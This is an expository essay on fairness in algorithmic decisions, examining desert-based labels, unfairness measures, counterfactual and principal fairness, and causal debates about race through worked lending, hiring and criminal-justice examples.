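No bank can observe Y*, so the most it can hope to know is how probable Y* = 1 is for a person with given characteristics. This probability is the desert decision rule:

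τ(V) = P(Y* = 1 | V).

At the third bank, τ is 0.7 for a good repayment record and 0.2 for a poor one. Zhang and colleagues prove two useful properties of τ, and both follow quickly from conditional independence.

The first is that τ is the best predictor of Y* under cross-entropy loss, a common way of penalising wrong probabilities. If a rule gives someone the score d, the loss is −log d when they are deserving and −log(1 − d) when they are not. A score of 0.9 thus costs 0.11 if the person is deserving and 2.30 if they are not. Now consider all the applicants in group s with characteristics v, and let p be the share of them who deserve approval. Their average loss is

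L(d) = −p log d − (1 − p) log(1 − d),

and its slope is

L′(d) = (d − p) / (d(1 − d)).

The slope is negative when d is below p and positive when d is above it, so the loss is lowest at d = p. By conditional independence, p equals τ(v) in both groups. Scoring everyone with τ(V) therefore gives the lowest possible loss for every type of applicant, even compared with rules that also use S.

The second property is calibration: Y* is independent of S given τ(V). Consider the people in group s for whom τ(V) = t. They may have different characteristics, but for each set of characteristics the share who are deserving is t, so it is also t among all of them together:

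P(Y* = 1 | S = s, τ(V) = t) = E[τ(V) | S = s, τ(V) = t] = t.

The answer does not depend on s. These scores are calibrated to what people deserve, while the first bank's were calibrated only to its officers' decisions.

However, neither proof uses the idea of desert. Both results would still hold if Y* stood for the cheap-labour employer's decisions without group bias. They show that τ is a good way to predict whatever Y* represents.

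### The mistakes that remain

A bank has to approve or refuse each applicant, so it needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the third bank approves all 500 applicants with good records and refuses the other 500. Three in ten of those it approves, for whom τ = 0.7, do not deserve their loans, and two in ten of those it refuses do deserve one. That makes 250 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and no rule based on S and V would make fewer on average.

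Mistaken refusals are also more common in the disadvantaged group. The bank refuses 40 of the 250 deserving applicants in the advantaged group (16%) and 60 of the 200 in the disadvantaged group (30%). The bank does not use S and knows τ perfectly, but deserving people in the disadvantaged group are more likely to have poor repayment records, so it refuses more of them.

If ε* consists of unrecorded facts, the bank can reduce these errors by asking more questions. An applicant with τ = 0.7 would have a probability of 1 or 0 once the bank knew everything relevant about her. If ε* were chance, the bank would have nothing more to find out, and it would be hard to say what the three in ten such applicants who are undeserving had lacked.

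### The degree of unfairness

Zhang and colleagues measure unfairness by how often the observed decision differs from the desert decision:

θ = P(Y ≠ Y*) = P(Y* = 1, Y = 0) + P(Y* = 0, Y = 1).

They call the first kind of error discrimination, because a deserving person is refused, and the second kind preferential treatment. When Ceccon and colleagues added discrimination errors to their training data, the models' fairness fell considerably more than when they reduced the number of disadvantaged people in it.

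Since θ is a share of all decisions, it can be small even when discrimination is severe. If 5% of applicants deserve a callback and an employer ignores half of them, θ is only 0.025. Zhang and colleagues suggest the conditional probability P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1) as a more specific measure. In this case it is 0.5, which better describes what deserving applicants face.

A comparison of approval rates between groups cannot replace θ. Suppose the third bank's officers approve 70% of applicants with good records and 20% of those with poor ones, in both groups. These are the deserved rates, but the officers may have approved the wrong people. If they approved the deserving applicants, θ is 0. If they approved as many undeserving applicants as they could, θ is 0.5. The approval rates are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the 10-point gap between the groups which one happened.

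On the other hand, θ includes errors that few people would call unfair. When the third bank applies its cut-off to τ, a quarter of its decisions differ from Y*, so θ is 0.25, even though nobody has discriminated and the bank has made the best use of what it knows. Similarly, if a clerk refuses a deserving advantaged applicant by ticking the wrong box, the mistake counts as discrimination under the definition. The definition does not distinguish bias from ignorance or carelessness, although Zhang and colleagues exclude some of these errors by assumption when they estimate θ.

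### Does the trade-off disappear?

Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting Y* avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They are clearly right if fairness means that the rule must not use S, because the most accurate predictor of Y* already meets that requirement, as the proof about cross-entropy loss shows.

*ABCFair* (2024) compares several fairness methods on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. The researchers trained every model on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes a similar result by Wick and colleagues, who concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion.

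A trade-off between the two targets remains. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.772 for Y but only 0.603 for Y*. Their own method had an AUC of 0.606 for Y and 0.820 for Y*, which will disappoint a developer who still has to answer for accuracy on past decisions.

The older trade-off also returns when people ask for more than a rule that leaves out S. The third bank refuses 30% of deserving disadvantaged applicants and 16% of deserving advantaged ones, and many people would want those rates to be equal. The way to equalise them with the fewest added mistakes is to refuse 50 of the 300 advantaged applicants with good records, chosen at random, which raises the number of mistakes from 250 to 270. Approving more disadvantaged applicants instead would mean accepting 140 people with poor records, most of them undeserving, and would raise the number to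 334. These mistakes are all measured against Y*, so biased records do not explain the trade-off.

Lenders usually care about money, which they can lose by lending to deserving applicants such as the factory worker. Zhang and colleagues also suggest interpreting U* as the utility of approving the loan. If this is the bank's utility, predicting Y* costs the bank nothing, but then Y* = 1 means only that the loan is worth making for the bank. If Y* is desert, the bank may have to give up some profit to be fair, however well it predicts Y*.

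### Counterfactual fairness

Other definitions of fairness also refer to things that nobody can observe. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Checking this requires a causal model. One uses the person's record to infer the background factors that their group did not cause, changes the group in the model, and then works out what their other characteristics and the decision would have been.

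This test holds the background factors fixed and lets everything that the sensitive attribute affects change with it, including much of V. Suppose prejudiced employers keep a man from the disadvantaged group out of work, and people without work default more often. He would have a job if he belonged to the other group, so a lender who refuses him because he is unemployed treats him unfairly under this definition. Kusner and colleagues call default the "objectively ideal measure" for lending decisions, but their definition forbids lenders to base decisions on it when group membership is one of its causes. If employment is part of V, τ(V) instead compares the man with unemployed people in the other group.

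A variant in *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) is closer to conditioning on V. It keeps the nonsensitive direct causes of the outcome at their observed values. For example, if we imagine a female job applicant as a man, her first name could change but her education could not, because education directly affects how well she would do the job.

Counterfactual fairness doesn't define what anyone deserves. Kusner and colleagues note that their definition does not depend on how good a predictor is, and it allows some very bad ones. A bank that lent only to people born in March would be counterfactually fair with respect to race, since race does not affect anyone's month of birth.

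Their own application is more sensible. Using a survey of 21,790 US law students, they assumed that an unobserved trait called knowledge, independent of race and sex, influenced students' earlier grades, admission test scores and first-year law school grades. They then predicted the first-year grades from estimates of this trait. The typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the recorded features, including race and sex. But they also believed that race and sex had biased the first-year grades, so the full model may have been more accurate partly because it predicted that bias. Knowledge is a plausible desert base for a place at law school, but the predictions were based on it because of the model they chose, and the definition would have accepted other traits.

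### Principal fairness

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compare people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain or release people awaiting trial. Arrestees fall into four types, depending on whether they would commit a new crime if released and whether they would if detained. The judge's decision must be independent of the sensitive attribute within each type. Nobody can observe a person's type directly, because each person is either detained or released, and only the outcome of that decision is seen.

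| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Detained in group A | Detained in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | yes | yes | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 |
| preventable | yes | no | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 |
| backlash | no | yes | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| safe | no | no | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 |

In these invented figures, the judge detains half of group A and 44% of group B. The decisions still satisfy principal fairness because the judge detains each type of person at the same rate in both groups, for example 80% of dangerous people and 20% of safe ones.

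Principal fairness neither implies counterfactual fairness nor follows from it. Imai and Jiang construct a rule that sets a higher bar for one group than for the other. People in that group tend to score higher on a recorded characteristic, so the rule selects 36% of each group within every type and therefore satisfies principal fairness. But it fails counterfactual fairness, because it would select 20% of people if everyone belonged to the group with the higher bar and 60% if everyone belonged to the other group.

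Principal fairness is a standard for groups only, and Imai and Jiang accept that it may not guarantee fairness to individuals. It does not specify which types the judge should detain. A judge who jailed 80% of safe people and 20% of dangerous people would satisfy it, as long as those rates were the same in both groups. Comparing the judge's decisions with Y* would reveal the mistakes, but only after someone had decided what each type deserves. And if unconvicted people cannot deserve jail for crimes they have not committed, then none of the four types deserves it.

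## Why a deserved decision should not depend on the sensitive attribute

Zhang and colleagues assume that Y* is independent of S given V. They support the assumption with a sentence from a court ruling and with the loan formula, which leaves S out, but they do not derive it from the idea of desert. A derivation needs three premises:

1. What a person deserves depends only on desert bases.
2. S is not a desert base for the decision in question.
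3. V records every desert base, or the bases it omits are unrelated to S among people with the same V.

Let W stand for the desert bases missing from V. By the first two premises, V and W together determine what someone deserves and S adds nothing, so Y* = h(V, W) for some function h. Among people with V = v, only a difference in W can make one person deserve approval and another refusal. By the third premise, W has the same distribution in both groups among these people. It follows that

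P(Y* = 1 | S = 1, V = v) = P(h(v, W) = 1 | V = v) = P(Y* = 1 | S = 0, V = v).

The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a desert base is the fact that makes someone deserve something. But it assumes that the same standard applies to everyone. If a bank approved scores above 60 in one group and above 70 in the other, some applicants with the same desert base would receive different decisions, and at least one group would not get what it deserved. What an applicant deserves may also depend on the competition, for example when there is only one vacancy. If women tend to apply where the competition is stronger, a woman and a man with the same record may deserve different decisions, so V has to include the strength of the competition.

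The responsibility principle supports the second premise, at least in hiring and lending. Nobody is responsible for the race or sex they were born with, so nobody can deserve a job or a loan because of it. The weaker aboutness principle would not support the premise, since a person's race is a fact about that person. The words "for the decision in question" matter for attributes such as religion. A congregation may reasonably think that only a believer deserves to be its minister, but her belief has no bearing on whether she deserves a mortgage.

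### A desert base missing from the file

The third premise fails most easily. Suppose 200 electricians apply for a job, 100 from each group, and their files are identical. An applicant deserves an interview exactly when they have finished an evening course in wiring old buildings, but the application form doesn't ask about the course. The college that runs it is in a district where more of the disadvantaged group live.

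| Group | Finished the course (Y* = 1) | Did not (Y* = 0) | Share deserving an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| S = 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

In this example, nobody deserves anything because of their group, and two people who have finished the course deserve the same decision. But Y* still depends on S given V, because V doesn't include whether a person took the course, and S helps to predict that.

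With this omission, the proof that τ(V) is the best predictor of Y*, even compared with rules that use S, also no longer holds. All 200 files are the same, so τ(V) is 0.5 for everyone, and a rule based on the files alone would be right in 100 cases on average. An employer who interviewed every disadvantaged applicant and no advantaged ones would be right in 120 cases, but would turn away 40 advantaged applicants who had finished the course, because too few others in their group had finished it.

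In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) separates characteristics that contribute to performance, such as education and experience, from those that only correlate with it. In this example, group membership only correlates with deserving an interview. Hinsch thinks a correlate such as gender may still legitimately count in a statistical score. That is hard to accept if the score is meant to measure desert, because other people's evening classes are not a fact about the applicant. The employer could ask each applicant about the course. He could then be right in all 200 cases, and Y* would be independent of S once V includes the answer.

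Conditional independence is therefore necessary for a deserved decision only if V is complete. If V is incomplete, the deserved decision may itself depend on S given V. An auditor who found interview rates of 60% and 40% among these electricians could not tell whether the employer was biased or had telephoned each applicant to ask about the course. Independence can also hold by chance when V is incomplete, if the groups differ in two omitted bases for desert and the differences cancel out.

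### Redress for past wrongs

A stronger challenge to the second premise comes from past discrimination. Suppose a firm refused a woman an interview three years ago because of her sex, and she now applies again. Plausibly, the firm owes her an interview and she deserves one as redress, even if her record alone would not qualify her for one. This raises the question of whether she deserves it because she is a woman.

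She deserves it because the firm wronged her, and a man whom the firm had refused because of his sex would have the same claim. So the second premise still holds. But if nearly everyone the firm has wronged in this way is a woman, the base will be much more common among women, and the third premise is doubtful. Suppose that, among 100 women and 100 men with the same V, 30 in each group deserve an interview for their work. If the firm owes an interview to 10 of the remaining women, 40% of the women deserve one, compared with 30% of the men.

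Recording the earlier refusals would restore independence, but rather trivially, because the people with a claim to redress might all be women, leaving no men to compare them with. If a whole group had been wronged, as when a law bars all its members from a trade, a record of the wrong would reveal S.

How often redress affects Y* depends on what people deserve as redress. Someone wronged by one firm may deserve compensation from that firm, or from the state, without deserving a job at another firm that has treated her properly. A wrong done to an applicant's grandmother is not in itself a fact about the applicant, although its effects on the applicant's life may be. These limits suggest that redress justifies some individual exceptions more easily than a uniform advantage for a whole group.

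### A permitted difference between groups

Zhang and colleagues do allow for a uniform advantage. They extend their method to cases where the decision-maker thinks the disadvantaged group should receive extra support. Their examples of this view are Rawls's difference principle, the World Trade Organization's special provisions for developing countries, and corporate diversity programmes.

The extension uses an auxiliary variable, Z, a recorded characteristic that predicts what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly they are treated. Résumé quality is their example, with Z = 1 for high quality and Z = 0 for low. Let τ(s, z) be the probability that someone in group s with Z = z deserves the favourable decision. The permitted difference is

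κ(z) = τ(1, z) − τ(0, z).

Support for the disadvantaged group makes κ negative, and κ = 0 is the original assumption of independence. The decision-maker has to fix κ in advance. Now let μ(s, z) be the observed rate of favourable decisions in each group at each level of Z. Suppose also that unfairness takes only two forms, refusing deserving members of the disadvantaged group and favouring undeserving members of the advantaged group. Then, with any other characteristics held fixed,

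τ(0, z) = μ(0, z) × [μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0) + κ(0)(1 − μ(1, 1)) − κ(1)(1 − μ(1, 0))] / [μ(0, 1)(1 − μ(1, 0)) − μ(0, 0)(1 − μ(1, 1))],

and adding κ(z) gives τ(1, z). If κ is the same at both levels of Z, the formula reduces to τ(0, z) = (1 − κ)T(z), where T(z) is the answer for κ = 0.

Suppose an employer receives 400 résumés, 100 for each combination of group and quality. In the disadvantaged group, 12 low-quality and 30 high-quality résumés lead to callbacks. In the advantaged group, the numbers are 28 and 55. The table shows the formula's results for three values of κ. α is the share of deserving disadvantaged applicants whom the employer refuses, and β is the share of undeserving advantaged applicants whom the employer calls back.

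| κ | Deserving, S = 0 (low, high quality) | Deserving, S = 1 (low, high quality) | α | β | Unfair decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 18, 45 | 28, 55 | 33% | 0% | 21 of 400 |
| 0 | 20, 50 | 20, 50 | 40% | 10% | 41 of 400 |
| −0.1 | 22, 55 | 12, 45 | 45% | 18% | 61 of 400 |

Each row reproduces the observed callbacks exactly, so the employer cannot use the data to choose between them. The number of unfair decisions nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, and the top row has no preferential treatment.

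The bottom row also shows that κ changes the figures for both groups. Among the low-quality résumés, setting κ = −0.1 adds 2 deserving people per hundred disadvantaged applicants and removes 8 per hundred from the advantaged group, whereas an employer might expect it to add 10 to the disadvantaged group. The method now classes those 8 people as undeserving, although they have done nothing differently. Adding 10 to each disadvantaged figure would give 30 and 60 deserving applicants, of whom the employer had refused 60% and 50%. Unfairness would then vary with résumé quality, contrary to the method's assumption.

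Whether Y* is still desert depends on why κ differs from zero. If κ stands for an omitted base, Y* can still be desert, as with the electricians, whose κ is −0.2 because of the evening course. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several values of κ to see how much a failure of independence would matter. If κ stands for redress, Y* may also be desert, but a single figure for a group would credit people whom nobody had wronged.

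Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic arrangements to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, but a person can be among the least advantaged without having done anything to deserve more. Rawls also rejected desert as a basis for distributive shares. A κ for a racial group fits his principle poorly too, because it would give a surgeon's daughter in that group the same support as a cleaner's daughter.

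*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) uses "desert*" for anything that justifies unequal outcomes, whether need, responsibility or desert in the ordinary sense. With a Rawlsian κ, Y* is a desert* decision. It may well be the right decision, but it would be false to tell the refused applicants that they deserved to be refused.

### The test in *Carson*

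Zhang and colleagues quote *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, a 1996 ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. According to the ruling, the central question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". This resembles the assumption that Y* is independent of S given V, and Zhang and colleagues cite the ruling as evidence that their assumption is plausible.

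However, the court was asking about the decision the employer actually made, not the one the employee deserved. Cathy Carson, who was white, lost her job at Bethlehem Steel before the end of her probation. The company considered her a mediocre employee who could not get along with her colleagues. She agreed that someone had to be dismissed, but argued that it should have been a Black co-worker whom she considered more to blame. The Seventh Circuit declined to consider this argument about desert. The judges wrote that what mattered was whether race was the real reason for the decision, not whether the decision was the best one "or even a sound" one.

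The same court still applied the test in *Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health* (Jackson-Akiwumi, 2026). Kellie Wilson, a Black business analyst, waited eight years for a promotion while some colleagues who were not Black rose faster. The judge accepted that jurors could find the company's reasoning on pay and promotion faulty or mistaken. Wilson still lost because she had no evidence that the company's stated reasons were lies to hide racial discrimination. If the company misjudged her, Y differed from Y*, and Zhang and colleagues would count the decision as unfair.

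The legal test also concerns one person, while conditional independence compares rates between groups. The Seventh Circuit wrote that "Laws against discrimination protect persons, not classes". Suppose two supervisors each review 50 applicants from each group, all with the same V. One invites only the advantaged applicants, and the other invites only the disadvantaged ones. Half of each group is invited, so the decision is independent of S given V. But each of the 200 applicants would have had the opposite result had they belonged to the other group. Conversely, in the electricians example, an employer who interviews exactly those who finished the course passes the legal test, even though interview rates differ by 20 points between the groups among people with identical files.

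The ruling gives the assumption only indirect support. Most people share the court's view that race should not change how an employer treats someone, and if they are right, race should not change what anyone deserves either. But this does not show that V contains enough to make the rates equal.

### Can race vary alone?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl also cites the *Carson* sentence to support a causal account of discrimination. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) questions whether that account is right, drawing largely on *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019). That paper argues that one cannot change a person's race and keep everything else the same.

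Her argument starts from the common view that race is a social construct. On this view, slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the categories, and unequal treatment in housing, schools and work still gives them their meaning. Being Black in America partly means having a certain position in those arrangements. If so, an imagined person who is "the same but white" is either no longer the same in relevant ways or white only in skin colour. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) restates the objection in two steps. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, which roughly means that one could change race without changing the rest of the model. Social construction makes that impossible, so causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

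Kohler-Hausmann still thinks discrimination can be detected. She calls it a "thick ethical concept", a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams for words such as "cowardly" that describe and evaluate at once. On her account, a résumé experiment can be good evidence of discrimination without isolating the effect of race, because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials ought to receive the same treatment.

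Several replies accept that race is socially constructed but keep the causal test. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that researchers who put different names on résumés change a signal of race, not anybody's race. The result is informative because employers treat the name as a reliable sign. Weinberger also discusses two earlier proposals. Greiner and Rubin suggest replacing race with the decision-maker's perception of it, but an employer's perception today cannot explain how past discrimination affected an applicant's qualifications. Sen and Wasow suggest treating race as a bundle of sticks and varying one component at a time.

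Another option is to let related traits change along with race. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) prefers this if race is a social construct, and counterfactual fairness already works this way. But this approach is awkward for desert, because changing what a person has done may change what they deserve.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, goes further and argues that holding everything else equal is a choice. His example is a prosecutor who reads a file stating the arrestee's race, place of arrest and prior record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prosecutor charges 70% of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 40% of those arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, whatever their race. Comparing Black and white arrestees from the same place shows no effect of race. But if 80% of Black arrestees come from Brownsville and 80% of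 white arrestees come from the Upper East Side, the prosecutor charges 64% of Black arrestees and 46% of white arrestees overall.

Leavitt considers both the 0-point gap and the 18-point gap genuine causal effects of race, defined by how a prosecutor would respond to different files. Researchers can also hold some traits fixed and let others vary, and which traits they fix can determine what they find. In his re-analysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were held equal.

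Leavitt leaves open how a moral theory might select the right comparison. One possible answer, based on the first premise of the argument for independence, is to hold the desert bases fixed and let everything else vary. Being arrested in Brownsville does not make anyone deserve a criminal charge, so the place of arrest should vary. The 18-point gap is then the relevant one, unless the arrestees also differ in what they did. Prior record is harder to classify, because heavier policing may have lengthened it.

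The conditional independence of Y* is a claim about actual people who share the same V, so it can be true or false without anyone imagining a change of race. The objection bears more on the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a program that predicts success as a programmer. The program has no data on sex, but learns that people who studied mathematics do well. If being male partly consists in being more likely to study mathematics, the program has not really ignored sex. Similarly, if S means everything that race involves in a society, it may overlap with the desert bases, and the claim that S is not a base becomes doubtful. The claim is safe if S is only the label in the data, but then we may learn little about race from independence.

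The stakes are higher in court. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) notes that some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment, a legal category of discrimination, as an outcome caused by race. Under that definition, a statistical study that controls for the wrong things could discredit a sound complaint. Anyone who tests for independence given V runs the same risk, and should be able to explain why each item in V belongs there.

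### Equal prospects for the equally deserving

Loi and colleagues start from desert* and ask what a fair procedure owes to people who are equal in it. They use J for the degree to which someone deserves* a benefit, G for a socially important group that is irrelevant to J, and U for the benefit the person receives. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires that

E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

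for all groups g and g′ and every level j. In words, equally deserving* people should have the same average prospects whichever group they belong to.

They illustrate the problem with a fallible grader who marks 606 papers, each of which truly deserves an A or a B.

| Students | A papers given an A | B papers given an A | A grades that are correct | B grades that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
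| Buddhist | 2 of 102 | 1 of 201 | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| Muslim | 200 of 201 | 100 of 102 | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |

Grades are equally reliable in both groups, since two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs in each are correct. This satisfies the one formal criterion of procedural fairness that Hinsch accepts, although he treats unequal rates of recognition as a separate question of social justice. But a Buddhist student who wrote an A paper had almost no chance of getting an A, while a Muslim student who wrote one was almost certain to get it. If J is the grade a paper deserves, the grader violates the principle of equal chances.

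This principle constrains the decision-maker, whereas the assumption of Zhang and colleagues is about what people deserve. If J is Y* and U is the observed decision Y, Loi and colleagues require Y to be independent of S given Y*. Zhang and colleagues assume that Y* is independent of S given V. One can hold without the other. At the third bank, Y* is independent of S given the repayment record, and the bank bases its decisions on τ(V). It still refuses deserving disadvantaged applicants almost twice as often as deserving advantaged ones, so it fails the principle of equal chances.

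The bank could reply that J should be the repayment record. It treats everyone with the same record alike, so it would then satisfy the principle. This reply works only if the record is all that makes people deserving, but then τ could not be 0.7 for a good record, because everyone with a good record would deserve the same decision. The principle does not determine what J is, and Loi and colleagues say that it always needs a separate account of just outcomes. They also regard it as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Even a lottery satisfies it, though lotteries typically leave people with benefits or burdens they do not deserve*.

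The three premises of the argument from desert are not specific to race or sex. A birthday is not a desert base either, so Y* should also be independent of whether someone was born on an odd or an even date. Loi and colleagues also consider whether an attribute shapes how people live together, which the argument from desert does not. If a court convicts innocent people born on odd dates more often, those convictions are unjust, but for Loi and colleagues the procedure need not be unfair, because birth dates do not shape how people live together. If it convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, they call the difference unfair even when race did not cause it.

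## When relevant characteristics are themselves shaped by the sensitive attribute

Conditional independence lets two groups deserve favourable decisions at different rates if their relevant characteristics differ. But people may have less schooling, lower incomes or shorter work histories because someone treated them or their parents unjustly, and it is not obvious that they deserve less as a result.

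Suppose an engineering firm receives 200 applications for traineeships, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. The relevant characteristic, V, is a school certificate in advanced mathematics. For decades the authorities spent less on schools in the districts where most of the disadvantaged group live, and many of those schools never offered the course. As a result, 60% of advantaged applicants have the certificate, compared with 40% of disadvantaged applicants. In both groups, traineeships are deserved by 80% of applicants with the certificate and by 30% of those without it, who have shown their ability in other ways.

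| Certificate (V) | Deserving, S = 1 | Deserving, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| no | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

### Conditional and unconditional independence

Y* is independent of S given V, as the first two rows show, but not unconditionally, as the bottom row shows. The overall rate in each group is an average of the rates in the rows above, weighted by how common the certificate is:

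P(Y* = 1 | S = s) = Σ τ(v) P(V = v | S = s), summed over the values v of V.

Since τ is the same for both groups, the whole gap comes from the difference in their weights. The gap is (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1, and it would be zero if the certificate were equally common in both groups or made no difference to what people deserve.

Unconditional independence does not guarantee conditional independence either. If 90% of disadvantaged applicants with the certificate and 40% of those without it deserved a traineeship, the overall rate would be 60% in both groups. But at each level of V, disadvantaged applicants would be 10 percentage points more likely than other applicants to be deserving.

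Zhang and colleagues assume only conditional independence, whereas the model in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* would require the entries in the bottom row to be equal. Two of Zhang and colleagues' causal diagrams let S and the auxiliary variable Z depend on each other, so the quality of people's résumés may differ between groups. The two kinds of independence coincide in the callback experiment because it assigned names at random.

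Real applicants do not get their schooling at random. If the engineering firm takes exactly the 110 deserving applicants, the degree of unfairness, θ, is 0. It would still be 0 if the authorities had kept the whole disadvantaged group out of mathematics classes, although the deserved rates would then be 60% and 30%. θ measures only how the firm uses V, not any injustice in how people came to have their V.

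### Taking the records as they stand

One position is that this is right. On the usual view, desert depends on what people have done, and an applicant with the certificate has done something that an applicant without it has not. The firm also did not run the schools. *Relative notions of fairness* calls this the narrow view of equality of opportunity, on which decision-makers should treat people alike if they are alike now and need not correct for how they came to differ. The best argument for it is that a woman who spent two years on the mathematics course could fairly object if the firm passed her over for someone who would have done better had both gone to good schools.

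Even this view does not allow an employer to use every fact that predicts something useful. The chapter gives the example of women who may leave a job to start a family. They may cost the employer more, but they are equally deserving if they have invested as much in their skills as other applicants. The chapter ties desert to investments that people had good reason to expect would be rewarded. That supports the woman with the certificate, but it suggests a difficulty, because a pupil whose school had no mathematics course never had the chance to make the investment.

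There is also a practical argument for leaving the records alone. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, studied how visible male and female professors are in search engines and publication databases. They chose to test whether the results reflect the actual world without adding new distortions, because people disagree about what an ideal world would look like and no dataset could record it. This is sensible for a search engine, whose users want to find actual professors. The argument is weaker for desert, because people's actual certificates may not measure what they deserve, even though we cannot measure what they would have achieved in a just world.

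### Equal beneath the records

Another response is to deny that the groups differ in what really matters. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to base a decision on (the "construct space") from the records used in their place (the "observed space"). For instance, a college may want to admit students with perseverance but have only their answers to a survey about it.

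Since nobody can observe the construct space, one has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the records are accurate. Formally, the distance between any two people in the records differs from their true distance by no more than a small amount ε.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the true qualities, whatever the records show. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the least average distance one would have to move people to turn one distribution into the other, is below ε.

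The second assumption has two readings. It may be a factual claim that the groups are equal and that the records misrepresent one of them. Friedler and colleagues mention research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African-American students. It may instead be the view that the groups do differ, but that decision-makers should ignore the difference because people had no control over its causes. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as a single axiom because the mathematics is the same.

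A flawed examination and unequal schooling have very different implications for what applicants deserve. Suppose equally many applicants in each group have mastered advanced mathematics, but a badly written examination fails some of those in the disadvantaged group. Those applicants have done the work, so they clearly have a claim to deserve a traineeship. If instead their schools never taught the subject, they have not done the work, and the firm would have to teach it to them. An argument that they deserve a traineeship anyway has to rest on something other than their mathematics.

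Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, define both assumptions formally in terms of Y*, the quantity a model should predict. "What you see is what you get" becomes Y* = Y, and "we're all equal" becomes Y* ⊥ S. Zhang and colleagues assume neither, but they come close to "what you see is what you get" in Friedler and colleagues' original sense, because they accept V as given and question only how decision-makers used it.

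Yeom and Tschantz also calculate how much imposing equal rates limits accuracy when the groups' deserved rates differ. Suppose the firm offers a traineeship to a share r of each group. Then at least |0.6 − r| of the advantaged applicants and |0.5 − r| of the disadvantaged ones receive the wrong decision. These two shares add up to at least 0.1, so at least 10 of the 200 decisions are wrong, and accuracy, averaged over the groups, is at most 95%. In general, accuracy is at most 1 − d/2, where d is the gap between the deserved rates. A firm that knew Y* could reach this limit by refusing 10 deserving advantaged applicants or by accepting 10 undeserving disadvantaged ones.

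These decisions are mistakes only if the deserved rates are 60% and 50%. If the groups are equally deserving, d is 0 and equal rates cause no mistakes. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme is likely, and propose a parameter for the share of the recorded gap that is genuine. They call it α, but it is unrelated to the α of the unfairness mechanism. Someone has to supply this share from outside the data. If the firm's past offers went to 62% of advantaged and 42% of disadvantaged applicants, and the true gap is 10 points, the share is one half.

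### People as they would have been

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, offer a way to choose, starting from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. They argue that who counts as equal for a given purpose is always a moral or political decision. A society may decide that it, rather than the individual, should be responsible for the consequences of a person's ethnicity or sex. The fair decision is then the one that would suit each person in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, whether directly or through schooling, income or anything else.

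Bothmann and colleagues approximate a world in which people stay in the same group but the group no longer matters, whereas counterfactual fairness changes a person's group. They move each disadvantaged person to the same rank in the advantaged group's distribution. For example, a non-white defendant whose number of prior offences is at the 5th percentile among non-white people of his age gets the number at the 5th percentile among comparable white people.

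They illustrate this with the COMPAS data on reoffending. After the correction, predicted chances of reoffending within two years fell by an average of 9.2 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly changed on average for white ones, but 24% of non-white defendants received higher predictions than before. In one of the largest changes, the method reduced a 63-year-old non-white man's count of prior offences from 23 to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83% to 30%.

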